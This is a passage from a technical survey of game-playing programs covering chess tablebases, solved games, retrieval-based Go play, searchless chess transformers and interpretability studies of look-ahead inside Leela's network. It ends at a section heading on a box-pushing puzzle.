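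If a table stored only wins, draws and losses, a program using it could move between won positions without finishing the game, as Samuel's program could. Most tablebases therefore also store a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. A program that minimises the second kind of distance still wins, but it might capture a rook when it could have forced checkmate sooner.

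### How far chess tablebases reach

According to Plaat, Deep Blue had tables for endings with five pieces, counting the kings, and for some with six. Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed the first free set for seven pieces in 2018. revoof announced it on the chess website Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In February 2026, Lichess released a partial set for eight pieces, called Op1.

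| Pieces | Positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 160 GB |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18 TB |
| 8, Op1 only | 5.0 × 10^14 | 69 TB |
| 8, all | 3.8 × 10^16 | Not built |

Lichess' *Op1* explains how this set avoids most of the work for eight pieces. The set includes only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, and it leaves out those where one side has just a king and a pawn. Neither of the facing pawns can promote without a capture first, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position, which the existing tables cover. If another pawn promotes, the facing pair remains, so the new position is also in the set. Without this restriction, the ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn would require tables for 175 other eight-piece endings.

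Op1 covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in practice. This is because chess begins with eight pairs of facing pawns, and at least one pair often survives until eight pieces are left.

To look up a position, the server chooses a directory by the pieces on the board and a file by the squares of the kings, then calculates where in the file the entry should be. Even a position that needs hundreds of moves of correct play takes only a few disk reads to look up. The longest win that *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions takes 584 moves, though it requires ignoring the fifty-move draw rule.

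Lichess describes a full set of eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon". According to one estimate in *Tablebase suggestion*, a TalkChess forum thread, they would need 1,000 to 2,000 TB of storage.

Tablebases can make little difference to a strong program's results. In *Tablebase suggestion*, Jouni Uski posted a 50,000-game test of Stockfish with and without six-piece tables. The version with tables scored 50.2%, a lead of about 1 Elo point, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Stockfish's search and evaluation probably handled most six-piece endings well enough without the tables, at least in these fast games.

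### Solved games

Search and stored results can together settle an entire game. Takizawa distinguishes several kinds of solution:

| Solution | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of the starting position with best play |
| Weak | Also a strategy that secures that result from the start |
| Semi-strong | Also exact values and best moves after any mistakes by the opponent |
| Strong | The value and best play in every reachable position |

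Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after work that began with their program Chinook. They used retrograde analysis to build a database of the result of every position with up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the starting position until the lines reached this database, and proved that best play leads to a draw. As with alpha-beta, the proof could leave out most of the game's roughly 5 × 10^20 positions.

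Takizawa (2023) showed in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is also a draw. He started with the 2,958,551 distinct positions that have 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game, and estimated the result of each with a short search. He then selected 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would prove the draw. To prove those predictions, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program that uses alpha-beta. Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or about a billion for each one solved.

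The resulting Othello player looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search to the end of the game. It never loses from the starting position. But the game is only weakly solved, so if the opponent blunders, the player may miss a win and draw instead.

Takizawa later closed this gap for 6×6 Othello, in work published in its current form in November 2026. The program always plays one fixed best move in a given position, so the solution must cover every reply by the opponent but not every alternative for the program. A table of about 97 million positions is enough to play this way, though verifying it required examining another 43 billion. An attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after finding over 4 trillion, having got only as far as positions with 25 of the 36 squares filled.

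Connect Four has a strong solution that fits on an ordinary hard drive. Böck produced an 89.6 GB table of wins, draws and losses in 47 hours on one processor core. The program first worked out which positions could occur at each ply, then worked backward from the full boards at ply 42 to find their results, one ply at a time. It stored sets of positions as decision diagrams, which save space by keeping only one copy of shared patterns.

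The Connect Four table does not contain the distance to a win, so Böck combined it with alpha-beta search. The combined search confirmed in 9.2 seconds that the first player wins in 41 plies by starting in the centre column, compared with 128 seconds without the table.

Single-player games can have strong solutions too. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) reports one for a reduced version of the number-tile game 2048.

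### A Go program that retrieves similar positions

Exact lookup is little use in the middle of a Go game, because most positions are new. Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, tried retrieving similar positions instead. Their program plays on a 9×9 board and has a store of about 50 million positions. These are a random 15% of the positions from some 3.5 million games that an AlphaZero-style program played against itself. Each entry includes the board, the next ten moves, the result and the final board. To choose a move, the program goes through four steps:

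1. A previously trained network turns the current board into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. An approximate vector search finds the stored boards with the closest vectors. Humphreys and colleagues trained versions that retrieve different numbers of neighbours, such as two or ten.
3. Another network reads each neighbour alongside the current board and combines the results into one internal state.
4. MCTS starts from that state and runs 200 simulations, using a learned model like MuZero's.

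The program retrieves neighbouring positions only once per move, before the search begins, and the network learns how to use them. During training, Humphreys and colleagues split the store in two and made the program retrieve from the half that did not contain the current game. Otherwise, it could have retrieved the moves and result it was supposed to predict. Their baseline was the same kind of network with zeros in place of the neighbours.

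Retrieval made the network better at predicting the expert's moves and the results of games, at every network size tested. But cutting the store to 1% of its size made the predictions worse than the baseline's. The remaining neighbours were presumably too different from the current board, and the network had learned to rely on closer ones.

They then tested playing strength against Pachi, an open-source Go program that plays above strong amateur level on this board given enough time. Pachi used 400,000 simulations and chose the first six moves of each game to add variety.

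| Change | Effect on wins without search | Effect on wins with MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval instead of zeros | Small gain | Clear gain |
| Adding about 600,000 positions from games against Pachi | Further gain | Further gain |
| Random neighbours instead of similar ones | Worse than the baseline | Worse than with similar neighbours, but still better than the baseline |

Games against Pachi led to positions unlike those in the store, so the retrieved neighbours were less similar than in training. Adding positions from games against Pachi to the store reduced this mismatch and improved play without further training of the network. These positions increased the store by only about 1%, so a small number of relevant positions can matter a great deal. But the program did worse when it retrieved only from the Pachi games than when it used the combined store. The added games were also played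 against the same opponent as in the test, so they may help less against other players.

The result with random neighbours suggests that some of the benefit came from training, not from the retrieved positions. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that the network had absorbed some information from neighbours while learning. Search also made the program more tolerant of poor neighbours, since it could reject a bad suggestion after examining the moves that followed.

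Reading one more neighbour took the network about as much computation as running one more simulation. Humphreys and colleagues found tentative evidence that reading neighbours was an efficient use of computation, but their comparison left out the computation needed to find them.

*Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) found that retrieving past experience helped a program learn Atari games faster and reach higher scores. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) used board retrieval to help people instead of a search program. Its system compares a player's board in a puzzle game with boards from 13 other play sessions, then uses the closest ones to give hints.

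### When a lookup can replace lookahead

A program can safely use a stored result if the stored position matches the current one in everything that affects the outcome. In chess, these factors can include earlier repetitions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A similar position is not enough, as the two Go boards show.

Exact matches with stored positions are most common near the beginning and end of a chess game. Openings repeat because players keep choosing the same moves, and endings with few pieces have few enough positions for a table to cover them all. An opening entry, however, is no more reliable than the games or searches it is based on.

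The middle game has far too many positions to store. Op1 uses about 0.14 bytes per position. At that rate, Shannon's dictionary of 10^43 positions would take up about 10^42 bytes, or 2 × 10^28 times the size of Op1.

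## How strong game networks are without a tree search

A table can't hold every position from the middle of a chess game, but a trained network can evaluate positions that weren't in its training data. If its evaluations were good enough, the program could play well without a tree search, because training would already have done the computation that the search does during play. Researchers have measured how well networks play without a search, mostly in chess.

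### The older debate over search and knowledge

AI researchers argued about a similar trade-off long before such networks existed. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the dispute over "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980. By 1965 it was clear that the main AI programs all relied on heuristic search. Some researchers came to believe that intelligence depended instead on large amounts of specialised knowledge, and in 1977 Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert declared that the field had changed its paradigm. The new emphasis helped produce expert systems, which applied a great deal of knowledge about one subject.

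Newell, who admitted to being a partisan in this history, doubted that the paradigm had changed. Heuristic search kept turning up in the knowledge-based programs. Where it didn't, the problems were extremely easy compared with the knowledge people had put in. Newell concluded that an intelligent system needs two processes, which Soar's researchers later named problem-space search and knowledge search. Knowledge search, unlike problem-space search, doesn't have to grow explosively, because memory can be structured for fast access.

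### Recognition and calculation in chess masters

Psychologists had a similar debate about human players. De Groot had found that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players without examining more positions or looking further ahead. Simon and his colleagues explained that a master has learned thousands of patterns, and that recognizing them brings good moves to mind. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a difference in depth.

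Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels. They thought aloud for up to 30 minutes about one of de Groot's positions.

| Level | Mean rating | Positions considered | Average depth in plies | Different first moves considered | Minutes of orientation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
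| Experts | 2101 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A | 1903 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B | 1699 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Masters considered about as many positions as class A players, but they looked at half as many first moves and followed each one further. Average search depth rose by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points. A class A player followed the longest single line, which was 23 plies. Gobet suggests this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so didn't know when to stop.

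Players' ratings explained 29.2% of the variation in the quality of their chosen moves. They still explained 17.6% after Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions searched, so something besides the amount of search mattered. Recognition is the obvious candidate, although the experiment didn't measure it directly. The result comes from only one position, which may have been too easy for the masters. Experiments with tactical puzzles suggest a larger role for calculation.

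Gobet argues that knowledge affects search in two opposite ways. Familiar patterns suggest moves, which makes deep search easier, but they also help a player judge a position, which makes deep search less necessary. This fits an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, in which players rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23. In a chess program, the policy network supplies the knowledge for suggesting moves, and the value network supplies the knowledge for judging positions.

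### Training a network on Stockfish's scores

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a single network could learn. "Amortized" means that the planning happens in advance, during training. They collected 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion move values. Producing it on one processor would have taken 8,864 days.

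They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these values. The input is a position and one legal move, and the output is a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances, from 0 to 100%. If a network gave a 70% probability to a range around 60% and a 30% probability to a range around 50%, the move's expected value would be 57%. The program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value.

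In blitz games on Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster territory on that site. Against bots it earned only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points:

- People on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not share a common zero.
- People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network is bad at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced mate a value of 100%, so, like Samuel's checkers program, it has no reason to prefer the quicker win. It also keeps no record of its earlier plan and can drift into a draw.
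- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

They did not measure how much each of these contributes. The two ratings also come from modest samples, 174 games against people and 228 in the pool of mostly bots.

### The same networks with and without search

A tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs gives a cleaner comparison. Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and Leela in three versions each. The policy version plays the move with the highest probability. The value version tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the position it rates highest.

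| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 MCTS simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value-only version and 440 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 94% against the value-only version for AlphaZero and 93% for Leela. But Leela's value-only version came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. A better-trained network without search can therefore nearly match a weaker one with search, though adding search still makes it much stronger.

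Four hundred simulations is a small search, which took Leela about 0.12 seconds. The full programs are much stronger when given more time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from a computer chess list in April 2026, though that list is another separate rating pool. Similarly, in Go, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes AlphaGo Zero's network as far stronger with search than without it.

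The 270-million-weight transformer rated 2299 in the tournament, just above Leela's policy version. Stockfish rated 2711, 412 points above the transformer, when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, the same setting that produced the training values. It rated 2935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves. A position has around 30 legal moves, so the total time is about the same in both settings, and much of Stockfish's strength comes from how it divides that time.

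More accurate training values might not have closed the gap. In tests with a small network, the share of solved puzzles stayed between 83% and 85% even when Stockfish had up to ten times longer to calculate each value.

### What "searchless" leaves out

Some of the players that researchers call searchless do look ahead. A program that tries every legal move and evaluates the resulting positions performs a one-ply lookahead, which Monroe and Chalmers describe as emulating a search of depth 1. It doesn't examine the opponent's replies, so the network has to detect a coming recapture from the position alone.

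The 270-million-weight network does slightly less, because it receives the current position and a candidate move, so the program never constructs the next position. The program still runs the network once for each legal move to compare them all, and only a policy player chooses a move in a single run.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three designs using small networks trained on 40 million examples each:

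| What the network predicts | Network runs per turn | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the position after each move | One per legal move | +264 |
| The value of each move | One per legal move | +252 |
| Stockfish's chosen move | One | 0 |

Comparing every move appears to add about 250 points. Some of that gain may instead come from the training data, because the third network was trained only on the best move in each position, with no information about how bad the alternatives were.

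Playing without a tree search doesn't always save time. Leela's value version took 117 milliseconds per move, as long as its 400-simulation search, because the researchers evaluated the legal moves one after another. The policy version took about 4 milliseconds.

Stockfish also helped the transformer finish its games. If the transformer predicted winning chances above 99% for all of its five best moves, the program checked these predictions with Stockfish and let Stockfish choose among the moves. The training values also came from Stockfish's search, just as Leela's policy was trained on visit counts from MCTS. "Searchless" therefore describes only how these programs choose moves during a game.

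### Memory or general skill

Recalling exact positions can't explain the results of the network with 270 million weights. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. The overlap was larger in the ordinary test games, where 14.7% of positions had appeared in training, mostly those from early in the game. The network might still depend on new positions being similar to those it trained on.

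In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this by removing from ChessBench every position where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens. They also removed every position where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds of position can arise only when a pawn promotes. The researchers then trained a 270-million-weight network to predict Stockfish's chosen move, without giving it a list of legal moves.

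| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games, extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Games, two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

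The network had clearly learned rules that carried over to unfamiliar boards. In the unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were ones that moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king. The quality of its moves carried over less well. The last column exaggerates the drop in the Chess960 positions, because an opening position has several good moves. The network's choice was among Stockfish's top five in 66% of those positions. Agreement is more likely in puzzles, which usually have one good move.

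Whole games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Stockfish works out its moves from the rules in both games, so an unusual starting position hurts its play less.

On Lichess, however, the network's ratings were almost the same, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human opponents also play worse in Chess960, because they too rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished last in its tournament and was rated 1178 on Lichess.

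This network is far weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built, so its scores don't transfer directly to theirs. But the stronger network seems to have a similar weakness. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes its play as dropping closer to amateur level in Chess960.

### Chessformer and the results of 2026

The strongest searchless players now come from the Leela project. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a 191-million-weight transformer that adapts the links between squares to the position. For example, a link along a diagonal can count for less when pawns block the board. They compared it with an older convolutional Leela network of about the same size, fixing the rating scale by setting Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299.

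| Network | Policy only | Value only |
|---|---|---|
| Older Leela network | 2096 | 2168 |
| Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 |

Chessformer's policy version is rated 75 points higher than the 270-million-weight network and uses about 1/56 of the computation per move. Its value version is rated about the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (2470), though the two ratings come from separate tournaments.

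The new network raised the policy rating by 278 points and the value rating by 298. When Monroe and colleagues ran each network in the full Leela program, which uses tree search, the gain was only a little over 100 points. Search had probably been correcting some of the older network's mistakes, leaving fewer for the new network to fix. Draws may also explain part of the difference, since they are common between very strong programs and keep ratings close together.

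Chessformer learned to imitate the visit counts of a search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that this training doesn't quite suit a program that will play without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search afterwards. The training games also came from searching programs, so their positions differ from those a searchless player reaches.

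They therefore trained Chessformer further on games it played against itself without search. The training rewarded good results but penalised the network for abandoning moves that the original version rated highly. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 17 points (±8) and scored 52% over 1,000 games against the original. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the best result from many variants.

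Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of their test puzzles, compared with 93.9% for the original, but its rating was 258 points lower and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of strength in full games. There was already some sign of this in the earlier tournament, since the 270-million-weight network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was rated 171 points lower.

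Forced mates show where a single network run falls short. A puzzle counts as solved only if the original Chessformer's first choice keeps the mate at every turn:

| Mate in | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The greater number of chances for error in longer mates explains little of the decline. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would complete 99.7% of the mates in five. The first move of a long mate must be harder to find. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as difficult as an average mate in four, the network finds that move roughly 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). An exhaustive nine-ply search would find all of these mates.

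In 71% of the puzzles that the network failed, the solution was its second choice, so a short search that compared its top two moves might have corrected many of these failures.

### Are they grandmasters?

Several papers call these networks grandmaster-level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because the evidence comes from online blitz ratings and games between programs. Nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls used for earning human titles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Chessformer's policy won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but a player much weaker than a grandmaster could do that too.

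The ratings also change with the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess networks that follow written instructions about style, rated Ruoss and colleagues' three networks again in games against Stockfish:

| Network size | Original tournament | Against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | 2025 | 2403 |
| 136 million | 2259 | 2584 |
| 270 million | 2299 | 2505 |

The totals differ by up to 378 points, and the two larger networks swap ranks. Only comparisons within one set of games are reliable, such as comparing a network with and without search.

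### How much training replaces how much search

The ratings show that training can replace some lookahead, but not how much training replaces a given amount of lookahead. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Jones then had some of these versions play on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions per move.

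Ten times as much computing in training could replace about 15 times as much during play, with no loss of strength. Since log10(15) is about 1.18, this means that at a fixed strength

computing per move ∝ (training computing)^(−1.18)

If the network stays the same size, a program that needs a 512-position tree could then shrink its search like this:

| Training computing | Positions per move |
|---|---|
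| 1× | 512 |
| 10× | 34 |
| 100× | 2.3 |

The exchange ends at a tree of one position, where there is no search left to remove.

Whether longer training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. Suppose the original training used as much computing as a million moves played with search. Training ten times as long uses another nine million moves' worth and saves 14/15 of the computing for every later move. The savings equal the extra training after 9/(14/15) million moves, or about 9.6 million. For a single match, searching uses much less computing.

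Jones had expected computation during play to be far more effective than computation in training, because a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might occur. Jones was surprised that the two could be traded for each other so evenly.

The rate may not hold for chess or Go, since Jones's best networks reached perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board. But in a recent chess comparison, networks without search also beat a weaker one with it. According to *CHSM8*, a three-ply search raised a public chess model called ChessLFM from 1687 to 2001 points but took about 30 times as long per move. Two of the paper's own networks, each run only once per move, still finished 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM with search in direct games.

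A larger network can also slow down search. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago. If their results carry over to Go and chess, DeepMind could have got stronger programs from the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. But each position in the tree would have taken longer to evaluate, which matters in timed games. Stockfish's developers keep its network small for the same reason.

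### The diminishing return from deeper search

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the benefit of computation at play time as linear in the logarithm of the amount used. Each equal gain from extra search therefore requires multiplying the computation by the same factor.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with only 6.3 million weights, trained in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. It reached a rating of roughly 2400 with 64 searches per move and 3251 with 100,000. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the network gained about 850 points over 10.6 doublings of the number of searches, or 80 points per doubling. A player with an 80-point advantage scores about 61% against the weaker player. At that rate, going from 50,000 searches per move to 100,000 adds about as much strength as going from 64 to 128, but takes 50,000 extra searches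 instead of 64.

In Jones's experiments, each network's strength rose little at first as the search tree grew, then rose steeply, then levelled off until even doubling the tree no longer helped. Where the plateau begins depends on the game and the network. MuZero's gains levelled off much sooner in Atari than in Go.

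## Whether networks and language models look ahead without a search program

A network that chooses a move in a single run has no search program around it, but its layers could still work out future moves on the way to the answer. Or training could have given it thousands of rules of thumb about the current position, such as the value of a knight that attacks king and queen at once. Playing strength can't separate these explanations, so researchers examine the numbers inside the network. They have tested three claims that are easy to confuse:

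| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The network represents future moves | Someone can decode those moves from its internal numbers |
| The future moves affect its choice | Changing those numbers changes the move it plays |
| It compares alternative futures | Changing where one line leads shifts its choice towards another line |

A network can represent future moves without using them to choose its current move. For example, after settling on a sacrifice, it might represent the usual follow-up without relying on it. A network that does rely on future moves might still follow a single line and ignore the rest. Its computation resembles tree search only if it compares several lines.

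### How researchers look inside a network

Most of the evidence comes from Leela's policy network, run without MCTS. The most studied version is a transformer with 15 layers. For each of the 64 squares, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that sets how much one square's list draws on the other's. The score of a move depends only on the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

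Researchers test the first claim by *probing*, which means training a small formula, the probe, to predict something from the network's activations, such as where a piece will land two plies later. A probe might compute the answer itself, so they also train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

*Activation patching* tests whether information inside a network affects its output. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy in which the best move no longer works. Then they run it on the original position again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the best move becomes less likely, the network was using information held at that square in that layer.

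*Attention ablation* is narrower. It sets one attention weight to zero, so that a particular head can't carry information between two particular squares.

Researchers measure the effects of patching and ablation in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%, and one of 90% to 67%.

### A sacrifice and its follow-up

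Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied all three methods to about 22,500 puzzles from Lichess. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, because those were less likely to be solvable with simple rules of thumb. In one example, White plays a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. The network receives only the position before these moves.

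In the early layers, patching mattered most on the square where the two copies of the position differed. In the middle layers, the landing square of White's second move (h4 in the example) became important. In the late layers, the landing square of the immediate move (g6) dominated. The effects in layer 10 were:

| Patched square | Average reduction in log odds | A probability of 50% would fall to |
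|---|---|---|
| Landing square of the player's second move | 1.88 | 13% |
| The most influential of 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the second of these landing squares back to the first, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's 4,095 other weights together had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence for the second claim in those puzzles. In the others, the information either travels by more than one route or matters less.

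Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the player's second move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers tested this by cutting the links out of that square in the heads for the matching piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Cutting the links in heads for other pieces, or the links out of a random square, had little effect.

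A probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the landing square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These figures apply to hard tactical puzzles, not ordinary positions. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study followed one line per puzzle, so it didn't test whether Leela compares lines.

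### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The head was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in puzzles that do not.

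In puzzles with seven-ply solutions, the probes became less accurate with each move further ahead. Accuracy at the seventh ply was low, though still better than on a random network. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. The head in layer 12 responded to the same capture-and-follow-up pattern whether it began on the first ply or the third. This suggests that the network can reuse a mechanism at different depths instead of needing a separate rule for each.

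Probes could identify the squares where the opponent's moves, the second and fourth plies, would land, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they were distinct from those of the player's own moves. So there is evidence that the network represents the opponent's replies, but much less evidence that the replies affect its choice of move, as they do in minimax. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply in such puzzles may be too obvious to matter much.

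Cruz tested the third claim on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. These moves begin two lines of play, A and B. Patching the landing square of the player's second move in line B often made the first move of line A more likely, and vice versa. Leela therefore seems to use information about where both lines lead.

The shift from one line to the other has a weaker explanation. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the other even if the network scored each separately. If two moves both score 2, each has a probability of 50%, and lowering one score to 1 raises the other move's probability to 73%. A tree search also chooses between separately scored moves at its root, but deeper in the tree it compares several replies to each move. This experiment had only one continuation per first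 move, so it couldn't detect such a comparison.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives evidence that a newer Leela network scores moves separately. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern, such as an enemy rook defending a square. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features that influenced it most. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features, and by under 2% when the network clearly preferred one move. In those cases, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%. The network apparently processes rival moves in parallel, with little interaction between them until the final scores.

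The same study describes a position where White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Any one-ply search that recognised checkmate would have played it in both positions.

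### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined the network that Jenner and colleagues had used, and found a way to read a move from each layer. They switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the activations straight to the policy output. A tournament between the layers gave these ratings, with the first layer numbered 0:

| Move taken from | Elo |
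|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2268 |

Strength rises steeply in the last few layers, but those layers also discard some correct answers. The 8,648 puzzles described earlier, in which the solution ranks first at some stage and then falls from first place, come from this analysis.

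Those solutions might have appeared in the middle layers by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. They found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%, and cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered it to 1.0%. The follow-up still supported the right move, but something else outweighed it. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the solution stayed in first place until the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, after the last attention heads.

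The researchers suspected a preference for safe play. They measured how the moves favoured by each layer changed the values of Stockfish's old hand-written terms for king safety and threats, and found that late layers put more weight on safety. To steer the network, they calculated the direction of activation change that would make it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed layer 13's activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions, using a strength chosen on a different set of puzzles.

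On that other set, a general sample of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before, but failed 129 it had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the result supports safe-play preferences as a major cause. But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers that a layer had already found. It makes the network play more boldly, and bold moves are right far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions.

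As noted earlier, a tree search can usually correct these mistakes, because Leela's value output prefers the right move in 97% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much search this takes. They ran the full engine with its default settings, once with the normal policy and once with the policy from the next-to-last layer:

| Limit on positions searched | Solved, normal policy | Solved, next-to-last layer |
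|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search recovers nearly all of the solutions, but the last layer makes them more work to find. A player without search would still play worse if that layer were left out. The next-to-last layer picked the right move in only 76.7% of 23,601 similar puzzles that the full network solves, and its tournament rating was about 600 points lower than the full network's.

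A player without search cannot correct such an override during a game. Miłosz and colleagues cite the finding to argue for training that goes beyond imitating search, but nobody has repeated the steering experiment on their newer network.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

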